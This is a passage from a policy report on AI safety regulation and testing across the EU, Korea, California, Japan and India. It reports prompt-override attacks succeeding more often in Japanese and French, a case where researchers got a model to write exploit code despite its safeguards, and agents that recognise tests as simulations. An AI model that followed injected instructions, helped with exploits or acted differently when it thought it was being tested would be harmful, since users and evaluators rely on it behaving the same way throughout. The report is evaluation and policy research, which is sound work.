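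Its legal standing is less certain. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that using these powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". The code cannot settle those questions because it is only a way of complying with the Act and cannot extend it. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, so the phrase fits an accidental escape poorly.

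Even if the Commission is right, its strongest powers are poorly suited to these cases. Restricting sales has little effect on a model that isn't on sale yet. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider could also say it had shut down the model and moved on to another. He suggested that regulators might require measures such as limiting a model's internet access until the company fixes the problem. Such measures would change how the lab tests, and they would still matter after the lab had replaced the model.

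### Mistral

Mistral is the best European test of whether the law can produce a safety framework where a voluntary pledge did not. The company promised in Seoul to publish one but had not done so by the end of 2025. It backed the EU code in July 2025 and signed it. If Mistral has a model with systemic risk, it must now give the AI Office a framework or show that it complies in another way.

Mistral probably has at least one model above the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that Mistral Large 2 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. But Mistral released that model in July 2024, and providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

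Mistral's newer models may be below the threshold even though they are more capable. Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, has 675 billion parameters but uses only about 41 billion of them for each token. By the rule of thumb, Mistral would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations. That is a very large but possible dataset, and Mistral did not say at launch how much data it used. The estimate also leaves out some of the computing that the Commission counts, such as later fine-tuning.

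Mistral may not need a framework yet, it may have filed one that the public cannot see, or it may be late. When Euractiv asked in August whether the Commission had contacted it, Mistral did not immediately reply, and neither did Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. If a Mistral model appears on it, that would show that the company must have a framework. A public summary from Mistral would be more useful because it would show that a framework exists.

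Mistral has published documents on other subjects. Mistral AI's *Child abuse prevention* commits the company to preventing the sexual abuse of children in how it develops, deploys and maintains its models. Mistral also publishes model cards. ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card* (2026), an entry in a tracker of company documents, notes that the card describes resistance to attempts to override the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business customer gives a model. This information would be useful to customers such as banks, but these documents are no substitute for thresholds on biological weapons or cyberattacks, and how far Mistral has adopted such thresholds remains unknown.

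Many of Mistral's models also have open weights. The Commission could order Mistral to take a dangerous model off its website, but it couldn't retrieve copies that companies had already downloaded. Assessing an open-weight model before release therefore matters much more than having the power to recall it.

### European companies outside the safety chapter

Aleph Alpha, an AI developer founded in Heidelberg, also signed the code, but its published models are far below the threshold for systemic risk. It trained Pharia-1-LLM-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model released in 2024, on about 7.7 trillion tokens. That works out to roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, or 3% of the threshold, which is still above the 10^23 at which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose.

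A developer in this position must address copyright and document its models, including their training data and energy use, with some exemptions for open-source models. It does not have to produce a safety framework or a model report. Its signature is therefore not evidence that it tests for severe risks, and counting European signatories would greatly overstate how far the labs' safety practices have spread. This is not decoupling, because the safety chapter was never meant for such a company.

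Cornelißen points out that the Commission's warnings create no new duties for a company that only builds on somebody else's model, such as one that puts Claude or GPT into its own product. Falkenried, the imaginary insurance software company, can keep selling its claims software without writing a framework. It would become the provider of a new model only if it retrained one heavily, which under the Commission's guidelines generally means using more than a third of the original model's training compute.

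The law could still affect Falkenried by making its model unavailable. Cornelißen advises companies to design software that lets them change models easily, and to try out an alternative in advance. Access can end quickly, as it had in June when the American government blocked two of Anthropic's models. Falkenried would need to repeat its own tests on the replacement, because a second supplier's filters may not stop the same attacks.

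### Korea's AI Basic Act

Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, came into force on 22 January 2026. Like the EU, Korea uses training compute to decide which models need special safety measures, but its threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. A model must also meet conditions about how advanced and risky it is. Developers of models that meet all these criteria must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

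When the Act took effect, officials acknowledged that no model in the world met all the conditions. Korean models were far below even the computing threshold. LG AI Research reported training its 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 on 14 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb takes about 2.7 × 10^24 operations. LG would have needed almost forty times as many to reach Korea's threshold and nearly four times as many to reach Europe's.

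The penalties are also light. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. If a developer neglects its safety duties, the ministry must first order it to correct the problem, and can fine it only if it disobeys. Japan's proposed penalties would work similarly.

Korean companies have more reason to care about the rest of the Act. They must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and manage risks and arrange human oversight for "high-impact" uses, such as medical devices, hiring and loan decisions. Shortly before the Act took effect, the industry group Startup Alliance surveyed 101 Korean AI start-ups and found that 98% had no proper system for complying. Small companies without lawyers may have waited for the final guidance, and the delay in fines gave them little reason to hurry.

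A law can draw a company away from the labs' model of safety. The Act was one of Naver's reasons for switching to a framework for services. If Korea had set its threshold low enough to cover HyperCLOVA X, Naver would have had a legal reason to keep testing the model itself. But it would also have borne costs that its foreign rivals could more easily afford, and the government presumably wanted to avoid that while it was paying for a national foundation model.

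### California and the influence of European law

California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect in January 2026. The table compares it with the other two.

| | European Union | Korea | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26, with further conditions | 10^26, with annual revenue above $500 million for the main duties |
| Main document | Framework and model report for the AI Office | Results of safety work for the science ministry | Published framework and a report on each new model |
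| Deadline for incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code | No fixed deadline in the Act | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 30 million won | $1 million per violation |
| Fines possible | Since August 2026 | January 2027 at the earliest | Since January 2026 |

California's law gives the public more information than the EU code does, because developers have to publish the framework itself. It requires less in other respects and leaves developers freer to choose their methods. A large American lab that sells in Europe therefore has to give detailed evidence to a regulator in Brussels and publish its framework at home.

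METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might cover both the EU code and California's SB 53 in one document. The first version, from August, draws mainly on the EU code and secondarily on METR's own survey of the labs' policies. The November version adds SB 53 and a key showing which passages come from European law, Californian law or neither. So practices that began at American labs went into a European code, and an American non-profit then turned that code into a template that American labs could use.

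The code does not prescribe the tiers, so METR had to supply much of the detail itself. In its example for cyberattacks, a model reaches a tier when it can solve problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours, and does so half of the time. METR also suggests quick tests each time effective computing power doubles. It warns that its template may not fully comply with either law and is not what it would recommend if there were no regulation. The template shows what a company could write for European law, but only a company's actual framework would show that it had done so.

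In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for California's SB 53, separate from its voluntary responsible scaling policy. It can therefore revise the policy without necessarily changing its obligations under the law. A company abroad that wants to copy Anthropic now has to choose between the two documents, and the compliance framework may be safer to copy because Anthropic is legally required to follow it.

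European law may also change American practice directly. CSET argues that training a model above the threshold costs so much that developers are unlikely to make a separate version for Europe. If a lab improves Heron's refusals to satisfy the AI Office, customers in Pune and Osaka would probably get the same improvement. The argument is weaker for safeguards outside the model, such as filters and customer checks, which a lab can use in one country and not in another. A developer can also refuse to sign the Code of Practice, as Meta did, though it must still comply with the Act.

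Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published their frameworks before the code existed, so European law can't be credited with them. The parts that the code added are better evidence of its influence. If American labs start publishing estimates of when they will reach their next risk tier for the first time, the code is a likely reason.

The terms in these laws are already used in places where their duties don't apply. NTT wrote in its Hiroshima report that it took its risk definitions partly from the AI Act, and Japanese officials looked at the European and Californian thresholds when they drafted their own bill. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they take account of national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", so a Japanese or European standard could also end up in a Californian company's framework.

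The evidence behind a safety practice spreads less easily than its wording. A hospital in Osaka that uses Heron would benefit from reading the model report that the lab sent to Brussels, especially the part on what the safeguards failed to stop. But the code doesn't require the lab to publish that report in full, and a Japanese hospital has no right to demand it from the AI Office. Unless the lab shares it, the hospital has to rely on the system card and any tests its software supplier has run.

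## Safety tests and filters in languages other than English

A hospital's software supplier can start safety testing without a frontier lab's report, because many of the tools are free. In an afternoon, an engineer in Osaka can download a set of test questions and the program that runs them, without a safety framework or a board decision. Tools therefore spread separately from policies. But most of the best-known tools began in English, and the same test may measure something different in Japanese or Hindi.

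### Benchmarks, harnesses and filters

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. HarmBench, for instance, is a list of harmful requests. Some stand alone, some come with background text, and some are for copyrighted works such as song lyrics. A model scores well if it doesn't fulfill the requests.

An evaluation harness is software that runs a benchmark. Britain's AI Safety Institute released a free one called Inspect. Say's *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform* describes it as a software library for scoring a model's knowledge, reasoning and autonomy. The tester chooses a model, a set of questions and a scoring method. Inspect then sends each question to the model, records the reply and passes it to the scorer, which is often a second AI model known as a judge.

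A filter model is a classifier that any company can install, similar to those the labs run on their own models. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, labels each prompt or reply safe or unsafe. A company can also use these labels to grade a model's answers on a benchmark.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a small experiment using both a benchmark and a filter. The researchers machine-translated 100 HarmBench requests into Hindi and four other languages, gave them to one of Meta's open-weight Llama models and used Llama Guard to label the replies. The test runs on a single Apple computer in about two hours. They had to drop the 25 requests for copyrighted works because the model reproduced English lyrics on request but could not write fluent Yoruba. Including them would have made the model look safer on copyright in Yoruba when it was only less capable.

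On the other 75 requests, a safety gap between languages remained, but it was smaller than the one researchers found in GPT-4 in 2023. The size of the gap is uncertain because, with 75 requests per language, a measured rate of 25% could be off by ten percentage points either way. Llama Guard may also make more mistakes in Hindi or Yoruba than in English, in which case grading errors account for part of the gap.

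### What a translated test can get wrong

Copyright also caused a problem in a much larger test, which AI safety institutes from several countries ran together in early 2025. Under the test's rules, a model fails if it helps a user infringe copyright. One prompt concerned *The Waste Land* by T. S. Eliot, who died in 1965. But the Canadian graders point out in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) that Eliot's copyright expired in Canada on 1 January 2016.

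A model that helped a Canadian user copy the poem would therefore have done nothing wrong, and a model that refused would have been needlessly unhelpful. The benchmark would still have ranked the one that refused higher. In France, copyright generally lasts 70 years after the author's death, instead of the 50 that applied to Eliot in Canada. Even a perfectly translated French sentence could be a fair test in Paris but a faulty one in Montreal.

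Names and institutions need changing too. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe a later test in which the Hindi translators replaced M-Pesa, a Kenyan payment service, with Airtel Money, but kept some English words because Hindi speakers often mix the two languages. The software also needed care, because in one task an AI agent translated Hindi names into English and then failed when a tool required an exact match.

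Some questions in the 2025 test were translated from Japanese rather than English. They came from AnswerCarefully, a question set from Japan's National Institute of Informatics, which the Japanese institute translated into ten languages. As a result, testers asked a model in Telugu, an Indian language, about the parents of somebody in Yokohama. The reply switched between Telugu and English and ended with the birthplace of the actress Reese Witherspoon. It gave no evidence of how the model protects the privacy of people in Telugu-speaking cities such as Hyderabad.

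Grading safety tests requires knowledge of local manners as well as the language. Vij and colleagues found that models tended to avoid blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where bluntness can seem rude. In Farsi, the judge model often missed a refusal unless it came at the start of the reply. It also judged two similar ballads about a gunman differently when one used a Western name and the other an Afghan name.

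Borrowed benchmarks omit some local harms. Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. A Hindi-speaking team would probably want a category for caste abuse, which translating an American question set would not create.

### The joint testing exercises

The international network of AI safety institutes has published three joint exercises. The first was a pilot in November 2024, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. The next two tested many more languages, and each had a separate part on cyberattacks.

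| | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Two chat models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two AI agents |
| Languages | English and nine others, including French, Japanese and Korean | English and eight others, with Hindi added |
| Test | Up to 699 prompts per language on crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to override instructions | 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks of sensitive information |
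| Average result | 85% and 74% of replies acceptable | 46% and 23% of tasks passed |
| Judge models' disagreement with people | Up to 19%, depending on the language | 15–36% for one judge, 23–41% for the other |

In both exercises, the institutes translated the material and Singapore ran it on Moonshot, an open-source testing tool. Judge models and people who knew the languages both graded the results, and the human grade was final when the two disagreed.

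In February 2025, the chat models' safety in every language was within about 10 to 15% of the English result. That is fairly reassuring, but the average obscures a weakness against prompts that try to override a model's instructions. In Japanese, these prompts succeeded 64% of the time against one model and 33% against the other, compared with 26% and 23% in English. The Korean team counted 127 cases in which the Korean and English replies differed in substance. The attack worked only in Korean in 98 of them and only in English in 29, a split that would very rarely happen by chance.

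The French results show why an average can mislead a buyer. Overall, the models scored within about one percentage point of their English results. But in French they did 8 to 10 points worse at resisting attempts to override their instructions, and 6 to 8 points better on questions about private information. For a bank in Lyon whose assistant reads incoming emails, the weaker resistance to override attempts matters much more than the average.

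Most of these results came from a single run per language. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may well do better. A company that wants to rely on the findings should repeat the test on the model it uses. The questions are public, which makes this easier.

### When the judge misses half the harm

A team without enough native speakers may want to use a judge model for grading. In February 2025, the judge disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese replies, 8.3% of the French and 6.7% of the Korean. The Japanese team also published a detailed count for 400 prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property.

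| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, the judge caught | 41 | 11 |
| Of these, the judge missed | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable replies that the judge rejected | 0 | 0 |

The judge and the human graders agreed on whether Model 1's replies were acceptable in 360 of 400 cases, or 90%, but the judge caught only 41 of the 81 unacceptable replies. Agreement was high mainly because most replies were acceptable and the judge accepted them. A company that relied on the judge would have reported that 10% of replies were unacceptable, when the true figure was 20%. More questions would not have helped, because every error was an unacceptable reply that the judge accepted.

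Across all the languages, disagreements were most often over replies that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The judge often rated these replies as safe because of the warning.

A small team could still save time with such a judge. The Japanese graders found every reply it rejected unacceptable, so people could concentrate on the replies it accepted. However, the graders could see the judge's verdicts and may have followed them, so they may have missed some false alarms. The organisers kept the verdicts separate in the July exercise.

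Human graders are also an imperfect standard. Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same reply again. The Korean team suggested a scale with several grades instead of a yes or no. That would record the doubtful cases, but a company would still have to decide which grade should stop a release.

### Agents in Hindi, French and Farsi

The agents in the July 2025 exercise could use simulated tools, such as email and payment systems. They passed far fewer tasks than the chat models had, although the two exercises differed too much for a direct comparison. The pass rate in Hindi was about 37%, only three points below English. The languages had no simple ranking, since one agent did worse in French than in English (51% compared with nearly 60%) and the other did better (35% compared with 24%).

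The pass rate also measured both safety and ability. An agent passed if it refused a malicious request, ignored a harmful instruction hidden in a file or completed a harmless task safely. It could therefore fail because it was dangerous or because it couldn't do the task, and in English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The French team recommended a separate rate for each kind of task. A few agents' outputs also described the setting as a simulation, an example of the problem Bengio and colleagues warn about, in which models distinguish tests from real use.

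AI agents tested in Farsi sometimes looked safe because they were incompetent. Agents that started on a harmful task often finished it in English but only partly finished it in Farsi, because they could not operate the tools. The Canadian team that graded the Farsi tests expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. This matters to a supplier in Pune, because a good safety score in Marathi could mean that the model is safe or that it is not yet capable enough to do damage. The supplier can find out which by checking how well the model does harmless tasks in Marathi.

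The Canadian team also tried a small filter model called Granite Guardian on the Farsi prompts. It flagged all the fraud prompts and 96.5% of those about sensitive information. The team gave no figure for false alarms, which matters because a filter that blocked every message would score 100% and still be unusable for a bank's customers.

Automated grading was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. One judge model's grades differed from human grades on about a quarter of the Hindi tasks. Singapore's staff had to do the human grading in Hindi because India, which has an institute, was not a member of the network.

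Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues examined who did what in all three exercises in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote tasks, translated and graded, but there is no record of it running a model, and the same is true of Canada. The documents can't show whether either country wanted a larger role. Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in a test does not make an institute able to run its own. Similarly, a firm that only supplies native speakers for its vendor's tests may learn little about how to test the next model.

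Korea's institute ran models itself. It tested one agent five times at each of eleven randomness settings and found no significant difference in safety. It also compared models of different sizes. The larger models usually passed more tasks, but one did worse on fraud than its smaller version, and the institute suspected that errors by the judge were partly responsible. These tests don't show whether Korean companies do the same.

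### Japan's guides and its open testing tool

The Japan AI Safety Institute has written two guides for companies, one on what to evaluate and one on red teaming. It first published the evaluation guide in September 2024 and revised it in July 2026 to cover AI agents. The evaluation guide builds on Japan's guidelines for business and sets out ten aspects of safety, including harmful output, misinformation, fairness, privacy and security. Under the guide, model developers should test during training, and companies that build the model into a service should test when they do so. Both should repeat the tests when the data or the system changes. The institute expects the people who build the system to do most of the testing, but recommends using outsiders where independence matters.

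In September 2025, the institute released a free tool for putting the guides into practice. Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書 (2025年度版)* (2026) describes the tool. It puts 258 questions to a text-based AI system, and a judge model compares each reply with a description of the expected answer. Staff then complete a checklist of 92 questions on matters that the system's replies can't reveal, such as who is responsible for the system. The tool scores each of the ten aspects and plots the scores on a chart. Companies can also add their own questions.

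The tool has no pass mark, because a system that gives medical advice needs to be safer than one that recommends restaurants. The institute mainly intends companies to use it to compare the same system before and after a change. Each aspect has an average of about 26 automated questions, so if they counted equally, a change in two answers would move the automated part of that aspect's score by nearly eight points. Since a model may answer the same question differently on another day, a company should run the test several times before concluding that its system has improved.

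Eleven named companies, including NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, SB Intuitions, Preferred Networks and Microsoft, joined a task force on the tool. Members tried it and met monthly from October 2025 to March 2026 to discuss its problems. Some did not know how much testing would satisfy their own managers or customers. Testing only the model misses faults in connected documents and software, but testing everything can take too much work. Safety budgets were also hard to defend, because nobody sees the accidents that successful spending prevents.

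The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026) adds that the tool lacks enough ready-made questions for particular uses. It also lists Japanese concerns that the questions should cover, such as public morality and age-related risks. 村上's *AISIの活動紹介* (2026) describes a separate project, JAI-Trust, which is building a Japanese benchmark for the safety and security of generative AI. Questions written in Japan from the start should avoid many of the translation problems.

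The task force is good evidence that Japanese companies have tried the tool in order to comment on it, and have thought hard about it. But it is unknown how many companies run it before every release.

### When a borrowed test counts as operation

Suppose Hoshikawa, the imaginary company in Osaka with a tutoring app for children, runs the Japanese tool once with the standard questions. The chart looks good, so the marketing team puts it in a brochure. The company has tested a real product, which is stronger evidence than a written policy. But no result would have changed the app, so Hoshikawa has gained little except a score, and the test barely counts as operation.

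Hoshikawa then asks a school counsellor to write 60 questions about self-harm in the words that twelve-year-olds use. The judge model rejects three of the app's replies. The counsellor reads all 60 replies and rejects six, including one that starts with a helpline number and then goes badly wrong. Hoshikawa delays an update for a week and changes the app's instructions, and on the next run the counsellor rejects only two. This is clearly operation, even though Hoshikawa wrote none of the software. It doesn't yet prove an effect, because a fall from six to two out of 60 could be luck.

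The new questions would probably make Hoshikawa's chart look worse than the chart of a competitor using only the standard set. Companies that add their own questions can't fairly compare their scores with anyone else's, and a company that mainly wants a good chart has a reason not to add any.

The task force's members and the legal experts it consulted would like test results to help show that a company took reasonable care, which would give more companies a reason to run the tool. But a court would need to ask which questions the company chose and what it did about the failures. If the chart alone were enough, Hoshikawa's lawyers might advise the company to leave out the counsellor's questions.

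## Indian firms and safeguards that come with a purchased model

A travel agency in Jaipur that uses Claude, Anthropic's model, for its website chatbot gets a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make nerve gas. This inherited safeguard works even if nobody at the agency knows about it, and Anthropic, rather than the agency, trains it, tests it with attacks and repairs it.

On the five-level scale, the travel agency has an effect but no policy, budget or tests. Whether a firm has adopted a practice or only inherited its result would show if the supplier suddenly removed the safeguard. The agency would probably find out from a customer, while a firm with its own tests would notice the change and could try to replace the safeguard.

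India's large IT-services companies build AI systems for banks and insurers abroad, largely on American models, while a few younger companies train their own models.

### Three ways to get a model

A firm can pay to use a lab's model over the internet, download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers, or train one itself.

| | Lab's paid service | Downloaded open-weight model | Model trained at home |
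|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) building on Claude | A lender running a Sarvam model on its own servers | Sarvam AI |
| Who filters requests | The lab, plus any filter the firm adds | The firm | The developer, on its own service |
| Who monitors use | The lab, and the firm within its own product | The firm | The developer, on its own service |
| Who hears of incidents | The lab and the firm, if they detect them or somebody reports them | The firm; the developer only if somebody tells it | The developer, for its own service |
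| Terms that bind the firm, besides the law | Usage policy and commercial terms | The model's licence | Its own rules |

With a paid service, the lab can act against a customer directly. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, staff monitor use and may warn a customer, slow its access or cut it off. Filters also block some requests as they arrive. Customers who do legitimate work in cybersecurity or biology can apply for looser filters, which an Indian security company might need to use Claude for its ordinary business.

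A firm that downloads a model has more freedom to use and change it, but also more work to do in checking it. Sarvam's two main models, with 30 and 105 billion parameters, are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models. The licence lets anyone use and change a model and has no list of forbidden uses. But a lender that runs one of these models on its own servers has to read its own logs to find out whether the model has told a borrower something harmful.

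Some companies have used both routes. Sarvam based an earlier model, Sarvam-M, on Mistral Small (Build Fast with AI, *Sarvam-105B*, 2026), but trained its 105-billion-parameter model from scratch. Sarvam-M therefore started with refusal behavior that Mistral had trained, while Sarvam had to train this behavior itself for the later model.

### What the supplier's terms require

Anthropic's usage policy covers firms that build on Claude and those firms' customers. It has stricter rules for high-risk uses, such as deciding on a loan, an insurance claim or a job application. A qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before anyone acts on it. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved. Some wholly favourable decisions are exempt, so an insurer's system may pay a claim in full without review, but a person must review a rejection before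 it takes effect.

A filter blocks dangerous requests even if the firm does nothing, but these rules take effect only if the firm employs a human reviewer. A purchased model can therefore bring a new practice as well as inherited safeguards. Simmons and colleagues would call this coercion, because a bank that ignores the rule could lose access to the model. But Anthropic sees the request and the answer, and can hardly tell whether a loan officer read the answer before the bank refused the loan, so decoupling is likely here.

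The terms also change. Anthropic's 2025 *Usage Policy Update* limited the high-risk requirements to outputs that reach consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. The current policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, and applies to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation about an individual. The change matters to TCS, which is packaging Claude for claims processing at insurers and lending advice at banks. A claims tool that only an insurer's employees see could arguably have escaped the old requirements, but it falls under the new ones if it determines who gets paid.

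Anthropic's commercial terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, also bar customers from using the service to train competing models without approval. An Indian developer would therefore need approval to train a competing model on Claude's refusals and keep that behavior after its subscription ends.

A supplier's safeguard may conflict with a client's contract. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks. If a hospital's contract with its software company barred anyone else from storing patients' messages, the company would have had to choose another model or renegotiate.

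### Infosys, TCS and their clients

Infosys described its safety work in detail in its first *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). Every AI project must pass an impact and risk assessment, which includes privacy and copyright checks. Before launch, staff attack the system by hand and with automated tools. A Responsible AI Office monitors for newly discovered weaknesses, identifies the affected projects and sends their teams the fixes. The office also keeps a central record of incidents, investigates their causes and tracks each one until it is closed.

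If the process works as Infosys describes it, clients benefit from warnings that the model's supplier can't provide. When a flaw turns up in one bank's chatbot that might also exist in twenty others, the office can warn all the teams at once. The company has people assigned to this work and probably does a good deal of it, but it gives no numbers for projects rejected, launches delayed or attacks that succeeded. Instead, 12 of its 39 answers cite ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard it is certified under.

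Infosys's transparency practices also depend on the client. All seven of its answers about transparency and the labelling of AI content refer to what the client's project or contract requires. It "advocates" watermarks, for example, but adds them according to the client's needs, so a client that doesn't ask for labels may not get them. This is reasonable for a contractor, since the system belongs to the client, but it means Infosys can't give one answer about how open it is. It reports incidents publicly only when the law or a contract requires it.

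Infosys's four risk levels (prohibited, high, limited and minimal) closely resemble those in the EU's AI Act, which it cites as a reference along with NIST's framework. It mentions no frontier lab's safety policy. Infosys also has direct links to the Hiroshima process. In February 2026 it co-hosted a session in New Delhi with the OECD and Japan's communications ministry, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026). Its written policies therefore seem to draw more on governments and standards bodies than on the labs.

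The report also doesn't name the companies whose models Infosys uses, so readers can't tell Infosys's own safeguards from those that came with the models. Infosys published a second report in October 2026. By then, the form had a box for security duties delegated to a supplier.

Infosys has some safeguards that it can take from one model to the next. *Infosys launches open-source AI toolkit to strengthen responsible AI* (Gülen, 2025) describes a free set of tools meant to catch privacy breaches, security threats, biased answers and invented facts. The company's Responsible AI Office also publishes a monthly survey of risks. In the June 2026 edition, *Market Scan Report* (Infosys, 2026), the head of the office, Syed Ahmed, warned that companies no longer had the time they had counted on to build towards compliance.

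Infosys announced a partnership with Anthropic in February 2026 to build AI agents for telecoms companies, banks and manufacturers. TCS followed in June, with plans to give Claude to 50,000 of its employees. The announcements mention governance and regulated industries but don't set out who must test what, though the contracts may do so privately.

The division of work matters most where TCS will run the systems as well as build them. Anthropic gives the example of Diligenta, a TCS business in Britain that serves more than 22 million life insurance and pension policyholders. If Claude misreads a pension rule, TCS's staff are far more likely than Anthropic's to notice, because Anthropic's filters are built to detect misuse and a wrong pension figure looks like any other answer.

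### How Sarvam trained its own refusals

Sarvam AI had to build its own safeguards, whereas Infosys and TCS can buy theirs with a model. It drew up a single list of risk categories, covering standard and India-specific risks, and wrote an internal specification of how its models should behave. It then used an automated system to find prompts that got round the models' defences, paired these prompts with safe answers, and trained the models on the pairs.

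Sarvam's specification was "inspired by public frontier model constitutions", the documents in which labs such as Anthropic set out how their models should act. Sarvam names its source, which is unusually good evidence that a practice spread from the labs. It also used the specification to change its models. The published constitutions gave Sarvam a starting point, whereas a company buying access to Claude would never need to read them.

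It is harder to judge how well the training worked. The contents list of Sarvam AI's model card, *Sarvam-30B*, has headings for architecture, benchmarks and inference but none for safety. A bank choosing between Sarvam and an American model would want to know how often attacks succeed against each, in Hindi and Tamil as well as English.

### India's guidelines and the New Delhi commitments

India's government has mostly avoided imposing new duties on companies like these. The AI Governance Guidelines, which the electronics and IT ministry issued on 5 November 2025, leave problems such as deepfakes and the misuse of personal data to existing laws. Amal Mohanty, one of the guidelines' lead authors, told the German broadcaster DW that India's approach "favors self-regulation and voluntary measures", in contrast to the EU's.

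The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), divides the government's work among three bodies. An AI Governance Group and a committee of technology and policy experts provide strategic oversight. The AI Safety Institute does research and "technical validation" (checking whether systems and safety tools work). These bodies show that the government has adopted safety practice at the organisation level. Published tests of the models that Indian banks and hospitals use would show that the institute had reached the operation level.

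According to EY's *AI governance guidelines*, the guidelines also foresee a national database of AI incidents. CeRAI, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, had pressed for something similar. Its *AI Incident Reporting* found a critical need for a way to manage incidents and noted that India had no standard classification of the risks.

Firms that buy models badly need such a database, because each company in the chain sends its information somewhere else. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of serious attacks on its safeguards, and Infosys tells its clients and, where appropriate, regulators. A small lender in Pune would hear from neither, even if it ran the same model with the same weakness.

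For an Indian firm that builds on Claude, Anthropic's usage policy is in some ways stricter than the Indian government's AI guidelines. The guidelines are voluntary, but Anthropic can cut off a customer that breaks its rules on AI-assisted loan decisions. The firm must still follow Indian banking and privacy law. The arrangement is uncomfortable for India because its government has no formal say in Anthropic's policy.

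India also obtained promises from developers at its AI summit in February 2026. On 19 February the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes as voluntary. The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere among the participating companies, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket, but not Infosys or TCS.

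The companies promised to share anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use AI, to inform policy on jobs and other subjects, and to improve the testing of AI in different languages and cultural settings. Neither promise covers weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so they have little in common with the commitments made in Seoul. Better language testing could still do more for Indian users than another safety framework, because translated tests and automated grading have been unreliable in Hindi.

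It is unknown whether the promises have changed what any company does. Anthropic was already publishing findings about use. In its February announcement with Infosys, it reported that nearly half of Claude use in India involved building applications, modernising systems and releasing software. Sarvam reports its models' performance in 22 Indian languages, but it would need those tests to sell its products anyway. If an American lab began publishing refusal rates in Hindi, Bengali and Tamil for each new model, that would be better evidence that the promises had an effect.

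### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either version. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented.

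The US government's order limiting foreign access to two Anthropic models arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday in Washington, almost 3 a.m. on Saturday in Bengaluru, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Buying access through another company did not help, because Anthropic also asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

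Anthropic's customers abroad lost access to Fable 5 because American officials thought one of its safeguards had failed. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic then tested several weaker models, including a Chinese one, and found that they could do the same. The customers had not built the safeguard and could not inspect it.

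The immediate damage seems to have been small. According to Forrester's *Total Recall*, most companies had not yet built anything important on models that were three days old. Analysts in Business Today's *Indian IT's AI partnerships face first sovereignty scare* (2026) expected no immediate disruption at the Indian IT companies, many of whose projects were still moving out of the pilot stage. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. The episode is therefore good evidence of how quickly access can end, but little evidence of how firms would cope with losing a model they had used for a year.

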